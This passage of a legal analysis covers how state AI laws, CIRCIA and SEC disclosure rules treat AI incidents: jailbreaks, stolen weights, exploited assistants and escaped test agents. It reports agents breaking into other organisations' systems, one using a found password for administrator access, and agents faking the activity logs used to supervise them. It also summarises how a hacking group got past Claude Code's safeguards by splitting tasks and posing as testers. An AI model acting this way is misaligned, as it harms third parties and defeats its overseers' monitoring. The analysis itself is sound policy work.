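*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the Carnegie report that Chen worked on, lists the triage of incident information, or deciding which reports need attention first, among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Its lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Two people who worked on it have since joined companies that SB 53 regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, joined OpenAI.

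The report presents SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, the public may be exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence they need. On that view, incident reports both help officials respond to a danger and inform lawmakers about AI risk, and these purposes can require different priorities.

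Suppose Cal OES receives two reports at once. In one, a test agent escaped through a badly configured network, a patient was injured, and the developer has already shut the agent down. In the other, an agent hurt nobody but spent a month falsifying the records its developer used to monitor it. An emergency responder would start with the first report, while someone studying trends in AI risk would start with the second. The second may also be more urgent if other copies of that model are still running.

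Cal OES must also decide how much weight to give the legal definition of a critical safety incident. Setting aside every report that doesn't meet it would save time and keep the annual count tidy, but would also exclude a researcher's working jailbreak for weapons instructions. It would be safer to ask first whether the danger is continuing and whether other models share the flaw, and then settle the legal category. The portal's form doesn't encourage this, since reporters are asked why the event qualifies but not whether the flaw still works.

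Showing a report to more experts makes it more likely that someone will understand it, but also that it will leak. A report that describes only the consequences of a flaw can circulate quite widely, while one that explains how to exploit the flaw should stay with a few people.

California's deadlines limit how much triage can help in an emergency. The 24-hour notice may go to a local police department, and the report to Cal OES may arrive two weeks later. Unless the police know to call Cal-CSIC, the state's AI specialists could be among the last to hear about the emergency.

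Ziosi and colleagues also say that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. For now, too little information looks like a bigger problem than too many reports, because the mandatory reports are probably few and can be very short. If the office does receive too many reports, they are more likely to come from the public, and the office may leave those unread.

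### The Attorney General

If a developer fails to report, only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty. The penalty depends on severity and can be up to $1 million per violation. Failing to report an incident and failing to follow the incident procedures in the company's own framework could count as two violations. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the California Legislature analysis.

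California's older Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but total penalties can be much larger because courts may count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. This may help explain why Bonta's complaint against OpenAI relies on that law, although SB 53 also doesn't cover most of the conduct he alleges.

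The Attorney General can also compel answers. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had more than 80 losses of control, more than outside researchers had found. But the Associated Press reported that Bonta says the true extent of the company's violations remains unknown because of its lack of transparency, although OpenAI says it has cooperated.

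Employees are another source of reports, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the Attorney General. Lawmakers removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed, so a contractor who tests models for a developer may know as much about a flaw as the staff do but have less protection for reporting it. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If true, this would make even the employees the law protects less likely to report.

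### New York and Illinois

In New York, DIGIT, the new office within DFS, has discretion to share incident reports with other government bodies, including the state's Attorney General, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm expects that DFS may try to take a leading role on AI, as it has in cybersecurity.

DFS has two advantages over Cal OES. It can write rules, so it could require follow-up to a first report, and the lack of that requirement is the largest gap in California's system. It also has dedicated funding from large developers, similar to what it already charges banks and insurers for their supervision. The section of SB 53 that gives Cal OES its reporting work charges developers nothing. The size of DIGIT's staff does not appear to be public.

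DFS's annual reports begin January 1, 2028, a year after California's, and can cover more. They must include anonymized information about incidents, anything else DFS considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the law it recommends. DFS could therefore tell the governor and legislative leaders that researchers keep finding serious jailbreaks, even if none has led to a reportable incident.

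Illinois developers must report to both the Attorney General and the emergency-management agency. The state's enforcement lawyers therefore won't have to wait for a referral, but developers may write more cautiously knowing that those lawyers will read the reports. The emergency agency also regulates radioactive materials, so it has experience supervising technical hazards, though of a very different kind. The agency lacks DFS's power to write rules, so it may depend on the yearly audits for details that the first reports leave out.

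### The six cases at the state offices

| Case | How a state office might hear of it | What the office must do |
|---|---|---|
| Reported jailbreak | The researcher uses the public reporting route | Nothing; it may review the report |
| Misused model | The developer reports it, if the harm is great enough | Review the report |
| Exploited assistant | Probably not through the AI laws | Nothing under the AI laws |
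| Discovered capability | A large developer includes it in a risk summary | In California, limit access to the summary |
| Stolen weights | The developer volunteers it, or an employee reports it | Nothing, unless the theft has led to death or injury |
| Escaped test agent | The developer volunteers it, or the Attorney General investigates | Review the developer's report, if the escape meets the definition |

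Of these, discovered capabilities get the oddest treatment in California. Cal OES must restrict risk summaries to staff with a specific need to know, but SB 53 does not expressly require anyone to review them. Summaries are also missing from the list of documents that the office may send to the federal government. Cal OES would therefore have clearer authority to send the FBI a report of one injured patient than a summary disclosing that an unreleased model could attack power grids on its own. Snow testified that Cal-CSIC intends to use the summaries to identify patterns of risk that attackers might exploit, so the office evidently plans to read them. It would still have to decide whether its general powers let it share what it learned.

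## Does CIRCIA reach the compromise or misuse of an AI model?

CIRCIA's reporting requirements, which are not yet binding, would cover many attacks on AI systems but almost never a flaw that nobody has used. Under the rule that CISA proposed in 2024, a developer whose model weights were stolen would probably have to tell the agency within 72 hours, even if the theft had hurt nobody. If criminals used a model to attack someone else, its developer would probably have nothing to report, because the duty falls on the company that suffers the attack.

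### Where the rule stands

The U.S. Code gave CISA 18 months from the proposal of April 4, 2024 to issue the final CIRCIA rule, so the rule is more than a year late. The White House has been reviewing it since October 1, and CISA does not appear to have published it by early December. Such reviews can take up to 90 days (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*), so this one could last until the end of December. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

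The White House has not released the draft. Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* says it is unclear how extensively CISA changed the proposal after objections. CISA likely changed how the rule overlaps with other reporting rules. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rule fit existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)). For now, the best guides to the final rule are the statute, which the rule cannot contradict, and CISA's proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024).

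Neither the proposal's definitions nor its coverage criteria mention artificial intelligence. Fein and colleagues' account of CISA's June 2026 town halls doesn't mention it either. Participants mostly wanted CISA to cover fewer companies and fewer incidents. CISA made no promises but repeatedly asked them for specific wording. AI developers therefore have to work out whether and when they must report from terms that CISA wrote with ordinary software and networks in mind.

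### From incident to substantial incident

Three definitions decide whether a company must report: cyber incident, substantial cyber incident and covered entity.

Under CIRCIA, a cyber incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually jeopardizes an information system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information on it. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who shouldn't have it, integrity means protecting it from improper change or destruction, and availability means that people can reach it when they need it. Federal law's general definition of an incident also includes occurrences that "imminently" jeopardize a system, but Congress expressly excluded those from CIRCIA's definition.

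A jailbreak usually damages none of the three. The user changes how the model answers, but not the weights or any stored data. The analysis is different if the attack makes a lasting change to the system or exposes someone else's information. For example, a prompt injection could write false instructions into an assistant's long-term memory or make the assistant reveal another customer's files.

An incident is substantial if it leads to at least one of four results for the covered company:

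- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in its systems;
- a serious effect on the safety and resiliency of its operations;
- a disruption of its ability to do business or to deliver goods and services;
- unauthorized access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider or other outside data host, or through a compromise of its supply chain.

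The first three are matters of degree. CISA would not normally expect a report if a company's public website went down for a few minutes, but would expect one after a large data breach. Persistent access by an unauthorized outsider would typically count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, and brief access to the most sensitive systems could too.

The fourth has no minimum size. CISA explains that Congress had in mind attacks like SolarWinds and Kaseya, where hackers reached many organizations through one supplier. The effect on each victim may be small even when the total effect is a national problem. This could matter a lot for AI because thousands of companies may rely on the same model.

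CISA reads the statute's phrase "require the occurrence of" as limiting CIRCIA to incidents that have already had one of the listed effects. It acknowledged that some other reporting rules cover potential harm or the discovery of a vulnerability, and that there are good policy reasons for both approaches. It also concluded that it could raise the statute's minimum threshold but not lower it. If CISA is right, it cannot use the final rule to add jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities that have not had such an effect, and Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

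The attacker's method mostly doesn't affect whether CIRCIA requires a report. An attack that an AI agent carries out is reportable on the same terms as one that a person carries out by hand.

### Which AI companies the proposal covers

The proposed CIRCIA rule would cover a company only if it belongs to one of the 16 critical-infrastructure sectors. The company must also either exceed the federal small-business limit for its industry or meet one of the proposal's own criteria, some of which apply to companies of any size. The sectors include information technology, but AI is not a sector of its own.

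A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue far exceeds the limit for software companies, which is in the tens of millions of dollars. It might argue that it is a research laboratory outside the information-technology sector, but that argument would be hard to maintain while it was selling access to a model.

Smaller AI companies would need to check the information-technology criteria. One covers any company that knowingly provides information technology to the federal government. Another covers companies that sell, license or maintain software with certain powers, such as "direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources". A coding agent that runs commands on its customers' computers fits that description well, while a chatbot that only returns text fits it less well. A ten-person company selling such an agent could therefore have duties under CIRCIA even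 if it has never trained a frontier model and so falls outside all three state AI laws.

| Company | Would the 2024 proposal cover it? |
|---|---|
| Large AI developer | Almost certainly, because of its size |
| Small company selling AI agents | Often, through the software or federal-supplier criteria |
| Large cloud company that hosts models | Yes |
| Bank that uses an AI assistant | Yes, whatever its size |
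| Hospital that uses an AI assistant | Yes, if it has 100 beds, is a critical access hospital or exceeds the small-business limit |
| Retailer that uses an AI assistant | Only if it exceeds the small-business limit |

Many town-hall participants asked CISA to abolish the size test. If it did, the retailer would probably no longer be covered, because the proposal has no separate criterion for retail. A large AI developer would probably still be covered if it sold agents or had federal customers.

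CISA would also have good grounds for expressly naming AI developers. The statute requires it to consider how far a break-in at a company, including access to "sensitive cybersecurity vulnerability information or penetration testing tools", would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure. A model that can find unknown flaws in operating systems, as OpenAI says Astra can, is close to being a penetration testing tool.

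Once a company meets the test, the duty to report covers all its systems. Fein and colleagues point out that an incident can be reportable even if it affects no critical infrastructure. A developer would have to consider incidents on its research computers as well as its public service, and a bank would have to consider incidents involving the chatbot on its marketing page.

### Flaws that nobody has exploited

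The reported jailbreak is not reportable under CIRCIA, because the researcher has shown that an attack is possible without carrying one out on anybody. The discovered capability is not reportable either. If a developer's tests show that a model can break into power grids, no power company's system is in jeopardy yet.

The statute separately requires companies to report ransom payments, even if the attack behind the payment was not a covered cyber incident, and its definition of a ransomware attack includes threats. Suppose a criminal finds a prompt injection that would let him empty a hospital's patient database through its AI assistant, and demands money not to use it. The threat alone is not reportable, because the rule excludes it from substantial incidents. But if the hospital pays, it probably has to tell CISA within 24 hours, even though nobody has exploited the flaw.

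This wouldn't affect an ordinary reward for reporting a bug, since the researcher is not extorting anyone. A researcher who demanded money not to publish a jailbreak would be a harder case, because he would be threatening to publish information, and the definition requires a threat to interrupt a system or compromise its data.

### GTG-1002 and the misused model

The best-known example of a misused model is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by breaking the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be a cybersecurity firm testing defenses.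 Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The group got into a small number of its targets.

If the proposed rule had been in force, the duty to report would have fallen on the victims. A chemical manufacturer that lost internal data to the group would probably have suffered a substantial loss of confidentiality. Targets that kept the attackers out would have had nothing to report, because CISA excludes attempts that a company's defenses stop in time. Federal agencies report under a separate law. Fein and colleagues note that the proposal leaves its reach abroad uncertain, so victims outside the United States may have had no duty to report.

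Anthropic itself would probably not have had to report. The attackers deceived its model, but as far as is known they didn't alter the weights, steal the company's data or interrupt its service. A jailbreak doesn't damage the integrity of the developer's system, even though the system no longer does what its owner intended. CISA uses integrity to mean protection against the improper change or destruction of information, and a user who misleads a model changes only its answers. The incident also wasn't a compromise of the victims' cloud provider, because the attackers used Anthropic's service as a tool and the victims need not have been its customers.

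Anthropic said it notified the organizations affected. Under CIRCIA, a warning like that could give a victim the reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred, which starts its 72-hour reporting deadline. If a developer tells a manufacturer which of its accounts the attackers used and which database they copied, the manufacturer can check its records within hours. A developer with no reporting duty of its own could therefore start the deadline for dozens of other companies.

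The victims' reports might contain little information about the AI. The statute requires victims to describe, where applicable, the vulnerabilities and techniques that the attackers used. But the vulnerabilities would usually be in the victim's network, such as a weak password or an unpatched server. Victims might not know that the intruder was a model unless the developer told them, and they would be unlikely to know how the attackers had bypassed its safeguards. CISA could receive several accurate reports about the same campaign without learning about the jailbreak that made it possible.

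CISA could still notice that the incidents were connected. According to MeriTalk, the voluntary reporting form that CISA updated in November 2026 uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' techniques so that staff can link incidents that look unrelated. But only the developer is likely to have all the attackers' instructions to the model, and CIRCIA would not require it to share them.

### Stolen weights

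CIRCIA treats stolen weights almost the opposite way from the state AI laws, because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt. The weights are information on the developer's systems, so an unauthorized copy is a loss of confidentiality. Whether the loss is substantial depends on factors such as the type and volume of the data. A frontier model's weights are among the most valuable things the company owns, so it would be hard to argue that their theft was a minor loss.

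The deadline also comes much sooner, because the clock starts when the developer reasonably believes the theft has happened, not when the theft leads to an injury.

The thief can be an insider. One of CISA's examples is an employee gaining administrative access without authorization, which could be reportable if it led to a substantial loss. An employee with permission to use the weights who copied them to a private computer would raise the question of whether they had "lawful authority" to do so, but permission to work with a file does not normally include permission to take it away.

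If the thief got in through the developer's cloud provider, the fourth result in the list would apply, and the developer would not need to consider whether the loss was substantial. The cloud provider might also have to report its own incident. If the developer had already published the weights, there would be no loss of confidentiality. CIRCIA probably does not cover a competitor who imitates a model by sending it millions of questions and training on the answers, since the competitor receives only what the service normally gives its users.

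A developer that paid the thief not to publish the weights would probably have a second deadline, 24 hours after the payment.

### The exploited assistant

If attackers steal customer records through a bank's AI assistant, the bank would probably have to report the theft. A large theft would qualify as a substantial loss of confidentiality whatever the cause. For a small theft, the duty to report could depend on where the weakness was and who was running the model.

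Suppose the bank uses a model on the developer's servers, and attackers exploit a flaw in that service to read 40 customers' files. CISA says unauthorized access through a vulnerability in a cloud provider's services meets the fourth test, which has no minimum size. A developer that offers its model over the internet probably counts as a cloud provider, since the proposal's definition includes any company offering products or services related to cloud computing. The bank would then have to report the incident even though the attackers read only 40 files.

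Now suppose the bank created the weakness by giving the assistant access to every customer's file when the assistant needed only one at a time. CISA says that a gap in a company's own access controls does not meet the fourth test, so the bank would have to report only if the loss was substantial.

A third arrangement, in which the bank runs a copy of the model on its own computers and the flaw dates from training, is harder to classify. The proposal defines a supply-chain compromise as a cyber incident within the supply chain. A hacker who tampered with the model before delivery would have caused one. A weakness to prompt injection that came from training is not an incident, so the bank could argue that nobody compromised its supply chain and that the fourth test doesn't apply. The same flaw could therefore lead to a report from a bank that rents the model but not from one that runs its own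 copy.

Both the bank and the developer might have to report. In a similar example from CISA, a ransomware attack on a medical-records supplier leaves a hospital unable to operate, and the supplier may also have to report if it is a covered entity. The bank could ask the developer to file for it, but it would still be responsible if the developer did not. Fein and colleagues advise companies to require prompt notice of incidents in their supplier contracts. A bank that licenses an AI model has particular reason to do this, because the evidence of the attack may be in logs that only the developer can read.

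### The escaped test agent

When a test agent breaks into another company, the victim is again the most likely to have to report. If CIRCIA had applied in July 2026 and Hugging Face had met the coverage criteria, it might have had 72 hours to report after first reasonably believing that an intruder had got in. It would not have needed to know that the intruder was OpenAI's. The agents reached little customer content, but they were active for several days, and CISA regards persistent unauthorized access as typically a substantial incident.

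The proposal excludes an incident "perpetrated in good faith by an entity in response to a specific request" from the system's owner or operator. This covers ordinary security testing, such as when experts hired to attack a company's network cause an outage. It would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had asked its agents to attack test systems and Hugging Face had made no such request.

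OpenAI's own systems may have suffered a loss of integrity, meaning an improper change to information, because the agents reportedly faked parts of their activity logs. The loss could have been substantial if OpenAI could no longer rely on the records it used to supervise hundreds of agents. Unlike SB 53's deception category, CIRCIA would not require evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI would have had two good replies. The stronger is that its own software, running on its own computers, cannot act "without lawful authority", a phrase that fits an intruder better than a malfunctioning program. The other is that OpenAI had requested the tests, so the good-faith exclusion covered their side effects within its network. It is doubtful that the exclusion applies, because it refers to an "entity" acting in good faith and to a "specific request", and nobody had requested false logs. CISA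 could settle the lawful-authority question by stating whether an autonomous agent that exceeds its owner's instructions can cause a cyber incident on its owner's system.

### Deadlines, protections and enforcement

The statute sets the 72-hour deadline, and CISA cannot shorten it. A company that pays a ransom within that period can cover both events in a single report. After the first report, the company must promptly send any substantial new information until it tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. For example, a company that discovered three weeks after an attack that a flaw in its AI assistant was responsible would have to tell CISA. The state AI laws are less strict because they make amending a report optional.

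A CIRCIA report could describe a flaw that attackers can still exploit. Town-hall participants warned CISA about collecting details of unrepaired vulnerabilities in one place, and the agency was open to suggestions for narrowing what reports must contain. CIRCIA also requires CISA to share a report with appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours, so more people may see the details. But CISA must also check whether the incident is part of a continuing threat and send anonymized warnings to others who may be at risk. SB 53 places no comparable duty on Cal OES.

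CIRCIA gives reporting companies more protection than the state AI laws do. Federal and state public-records laws do not apply to the reports, and reporting does not waive legal privilege. Courts cannot admit a report as evidence, although the company's underlying logs have no such protection. Regulators generally may not use information obtained solely from a report to take action against the company that filed it.

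That last protection could affect cases like California's lawsuit against OpenAI. If CISA passed an AI developer's report to a state, the state's attorney general could not base a regulatory action on its contents, but could still use the same facts if they were obtained by subpoena. The restriction does not apply when a state expressly lets companies use a CIRCIA report to meet the state's own reporting requirement. If New York accepted CIRCIA reports under the RAISE Act, it might be able to use them for enforcement.

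A report to a state cannot replace a CIRCIA report, because CIRCIA's exception for companies that have already reported elsewhere covers only reports to federal agencies that require similar information on a similar schedule. In the proposal, CISA identified no existing rule that would qualify. A developer that lost its model weights in an attack that also injured someone would therefore have to report to both CISA and the states.

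CIRCIA sets no fine for failing to report. Under the U.S. Code, CISA can ask the company for the information, then issue a subpoena if the company doesn't provide it. A company that ignores the subpoena can be taken to court, and CISA can refer it to officials who decide whether it may keep receiving federal contracts. A company that waits for a subpoena also loses some protection, because CISA may pass the information it hands over to the Attorney General or a regulator if the facts suggest grounds for enforcement.

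## Must a public company tell investors about a flaw in its AI model?

A company with shares on a US stock exchange doesn't have to tell investors about a flaw in its AI model just because the flaw exists. The SEC's 2023 rules require a public filing after a material cybersecurity incident, and a jailbreak that only makes a model give forbidden answers is not such an incident. But a company can break the law by not disclosing a flaw that makes its other statements misleading. The risk is greatest when a company first sells shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November 2026.

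### What the rules require

Public companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports, and Item 1.05 of the form covers cybersecurity incidents. A company that decides an incident is material must file within four business days of that decision. The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely material impact on the company.

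The deadline runs from the decision, but the company must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The SEC's Federal Register notice of the rules, *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (2023), gives examples of unreasonable delay, such as putting off a board committee's meeting for longer than usual or extending the company's own deadlines for assessing incidents. If intruders have taken a large quantity of particularly important data, the company may know enough to decide before it finishes investigating.

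Under Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's general list of disclosure requirements, a company must describe in its annual report how it manages material risks from cybersecurity threats and how its board and managers oversee them. It must also state whether those risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. A threat includes a potential unauthorized occurrence, so Item 106 can cover a flaw that nobody has exploited. But the company describes its processes in general terms and doesn't have to list the flaws it knows about.

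Foreign companies listed in the United States have similar duties on other forms, according to SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026).

### Does a jailbreak fit the definition?

eCFR's *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*, the government's online copy of the regulation, defines an incident as "an unauthorized occurrence", or a related series of them, on or conducted through a registrant's information systems. A registrant is a company that files with the SEC. The occurrence must jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a registrant's systems or the information in them.

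A criminal who jailbreaks a model violates the developer's terms of use, so the jailbreak is probably unauthorized even if he has an ordinary account. A developer might argue otherwise by citing *Van Buren v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2021 that a police officer did not violate the federal hacking law when he searched a database for an improper purpose, because he was allowed to use the database. But that law concerns access, and "occurrence" is a broader word. A jailbreak by a researcher whom the developer has invited to break its safeguards is authorized as long as he stays within the invitation.

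A model running on a developer's servers is almost certainly part of an information system, because the term covers electronic resources that a company owns or uses to handle its information and support its operations. A bank that rents the model also uses it, so the model can be part of both companies' systems. A copy that a customer downloads and runs on its own computers is not normally part of the developer's systems.

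Most jailbreaks fail the SEC's requirement that an occurrence jeopardize a company's systems or information. As under CIRCIA, a user who gets a forbidden answer has not exposed, altered or blocked anything that belongs to the company. The SEC's definition is slightly wider than CIRCIA's because it omits the word "actually" before "jeopardizes". Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* also treats "jeopardizes" as the key word in the definition. A researcher who exceeds his permission and gains access to other customers' conversations in an assistant's memory has arguably jeopardized their confidentiality even if he reads none, although a company could reasonably disagree.

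An attack "conducted through" a developer's systems counts as a cybersecurity incident only if it endangers "a registrant's" systems or information, so harm to someone else's systems is not enough by itself. A lawyer could argue that "a registrant" includes any other listed company that the model breaks into. That reading is weak, because the regulation defines information systems as those that "the registrant" owns or uses, and Item 1.05 is about the impact on the company that files.

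The analysis differs when an agent damages its own developer's systems. The SEC has said that an unauthorized occurrence can be accidental, so the developer would have difficulty arguing that its own software can't cause one. If agents in a test falsified the developer's activity logs, the developer would have a possible cybersecurity incident and would have to decide whether it was material.

The answers for a listed developer are:

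| Case | Is it a cybersecurity incident for the developer? |
|---|---|
| Reported jailbreak | Usually not, unless it exposes or alters the developer's systems or data |
| Misused model | Usually not, because the harm is to the victim's systems; a listed victim may have to file |
| Exploited assistant | Yes, if the attackers took records from the developer's systems; it is also an incident for the business that runs the assistant |
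| Discovered capability | No |
| Stolen weights | Yes, even if nobody has been hurt |
| Escaped test agent | Not because of the break-in alone, but possibly if the agent tampered with the developer's own systems |

### When is an incident material?

Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding what to do with shares. If an event is uncertain, courts weigh both its probability and its likely size. The SEC declined to set a dollar threshold and said companies should also consider harm to their reputation, competitiveness and customer relationships, as well as the possibility of lawsuits and government investigations.

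Suppose a listed developer has $20 billion in annual revenue. It discovers that three users have jailbroken its model to read other customers' files, and it blocks the method by the next day. The response costs $2 million, or 0.01% of revenue, and no customers leave. This is a cybersecurity incident, but it is probably not material, so the company probably doesn't have to file. The incident could be material if the files belonged to a government customer that then threatened to cancel a large contract.

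If the fix fails and the developer withdraws the model for six weeks, it loses about $1.4 billion in sales, or 7% of its annual revenue, not counting customers who switch to a competitor. That loss is almost certainly material. The developer could not wait until the six weeks were over to decide whether the impact was material, because Item 1.05 covers impacts that are reasonably likely as well as those that have happened.

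But if the jailbreak had made the model explain how to produce a nerve agent, without exposing any files, the developer might withdraw the model and lose the same $1.4 billion. Investors would care just as much, but Item 1.05 would not apply because nothing had jeopardized the company's systems or data. No other item on Form 8-K specifically covers withdrawing a product, though one might cover the consequences, such as a large write-down. The company would have to discuss a known and significant loss of revenue in its next quarterly report, and would probably announce it much sooner.

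The government could also force a company to withdraw a model. In June 2026, after a Trump administration order affecting Anthropic, Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue.

Some incidents are small individually but material together. The SEC gives the example of several attackers who exploit the same vulnerability and together disrupt a company's business. A developer whose assistant leaked a few files to each of 500 criminals through the same flaw should therefore consider all 500 leaks together.

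A bank must consider whether to report a theft of its customers' records even if the records were on an AI developer's servers. According to the SEC, an incident on a supplier's system may require a filing from the supplier, the customer, both or neither. The bank has to decide whether to file based on the information it has, but it generally doesn't have to question the developer beyond their normal communications.

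A theft of weights is the clearest of the six cases. The developer would have difficulty calling the theft of its best model immaterial, even before anyone misused the copy, because the weights are worth so much. But the theft of an old model that the company was about to publish anyway might not be material.

A company that must file may still leave out technical details of its systems and possible vulnerabilities if disclosing them would impede its response. For example, a filing about an exploited AI assistant could describe the lost records and the likely cost without including the instructions used to exploit it.

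### Have any listed companies filed?

Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, were public companies when their models reportedly got into outside systems during tests in 2026. Neither appears to have reported the break-ins under Item 1.05. Based on the public facts, neither had to, because the reports describe access to other companies' systems, and the cost to Meta or Alphabet was probably tiny compared with its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when their models did the same.

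Few companies file under Item 1.05 for any reason. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, a 2025 survey, counted 41 companies that had disclosed cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K since April 2024. Only 15 used Item 1.05, while the other 26 used Item 8.01, where companies can voluntarily report other events. The SEC clarified in May 2024 that Item 1.05 was only for mandatory filings.

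In 2026, Upbound Group used the voluntary route for incidents it considered "not material" and promised to reassess them if the facts changed, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a data vendor's guide to these filings. An AI developer could do the same when rumors of a jailbreak spread before it can assess the damage. The guide also says that River Financial filed under Item 1.05 in June 2026 and then amended the filing three times. Unlike the state AI laws, the SEC rules require an amendment when a company learns information that Item 1.05 requires but that was unavailable when it first filed. The company again has four business days to file.

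### When silence is misleading

Federal securities law bans fraud in the sale of any security, mainly through the SEC's Rule 10b-5. It does not require a company to disclose everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that leaving out a fact violates the rule's ban on misleading statements only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading.

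A Google case shows how this can apply to a flaw. In March 2018, Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had let outside app makers see private profile data. It fixed the bug, found no evidence of misuse, and told nobody. The next quarterly reports from its parent company, Alphabet, said there had been no material changes to the risks it had described to investors. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the bug that October, shareholders sued. A federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed in 2021, reasoning that a warning that something might happen can mislead if it already has. Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle.

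An AI developer could get into the same trouble. If it warns in its annual report that users "may" bypass its safeguards, but knows that a jailbreak for getting weapons help has worked reliably for months, an investor could argue that it presented a real problem as hypothetical. The investor would still have to show that the flaw was material and, in most fraud cases, that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Most developers already acknowledge that jailbreaks occur, so an ordinary one would be a weak basis for a lawsuit.

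A company can also face fraud claims over statements outside its SEC filings. The SEC sued the software company SolarWinds over how it had described its security. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let fraud claims continue over a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so those claims never went to trial. Still, a listed developer should treat its system cards as statements that investors may rely on.

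A company may also have to correct a statement that was wrong when made, or update one that has become materially inaccurate while investors still rely on it. Executives who know about a serious flaw that would affect the share price can't lawfully sell their own shares while keeping it secret.

### Private laboratories and public offerings

Items 1.05 and 106 apply only to companies that file regular reports with the SEC. A company usually has to start filing them when it sells shares to the public, lists them on an exchange or has a very large number of shareholders. A private laboratory therefore doesn't have to file a Form 8-K if someone steals its model weights. The ban on fraud still protects people who buy its shares privately, for example if the laboratory falsely tells them that nobody has ever stolen a model from it.

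A company that wants to go public must file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, disclosing the material factors that make its shares risky. The SEC's investor advisory committee recommended that registration statements also include the description of cybersecurity management in Item 106, but the final rules require it only in annual reports. The company can submit a draft registration statement confidentially but must make it public at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors (AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026)).

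An omission is legally riskier in an S-1 than in most other company documents, because investors can sue the company over a material misstatement or omission without proving that it meant to deceive them. If a laboratory discovers a serious flaw shortly before the shares go on sale, it may have to amend the S-1.

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on June 1, 2026, before the summer's break-ins became public. It made the S-1 public on October 26 and amended it on November 2, and its shares began trading on November 19 (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). Risks take up 93 of the S-1's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also warned that a serious safety incident at another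 developer could hurt Anthropic's own business.

Some of the risks had already happened. Four Anthropic models gained access to live outside systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one case, a model working on an impossible task found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organization's system, changed settings and accessed someone's personal data (NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*). Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. This account goes further than Anthropic's testimony at California's August hearing, where it described three cases and said no customer data was affected.

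The S-1 also disclosed a weakness that had led to no known theft. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* describes how Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model for more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft of the weights. Neither SB 53 nor Item 1.05 would have required an incident report about the weakness. It was relevant to investors because the delay could have reduced revenue and helped competitors.

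Anthropic's S-1 describes jailbreaks in more general terms. The company warned that attackers could get around its filters and monitoring, or that these safeguards could become outdated or be accidentally disabled (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It also cited a real example of the risk, the hacking campaign that used its Claude Code tool, but a reader still couldn't learn from the filing which jailbreaks worked in October 2026.

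Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic had written little about AI's risks to everyone else. The materiality test partly explains this. A jailbreak that helps one person make a poison could be very dangerous to the public and still cost the developer too little to matter to investors.

Since going public, Anthropic has had to file a Form 8-K for any material cybersecurity incident, and its first annual report, due in early 2027, must include the Item 106 description. If someone stole its weights today, Anthropic might have to tell the public within days, even though SB 53 would require a report to Cal OES only if someone died or was injured.

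### The national-security delay

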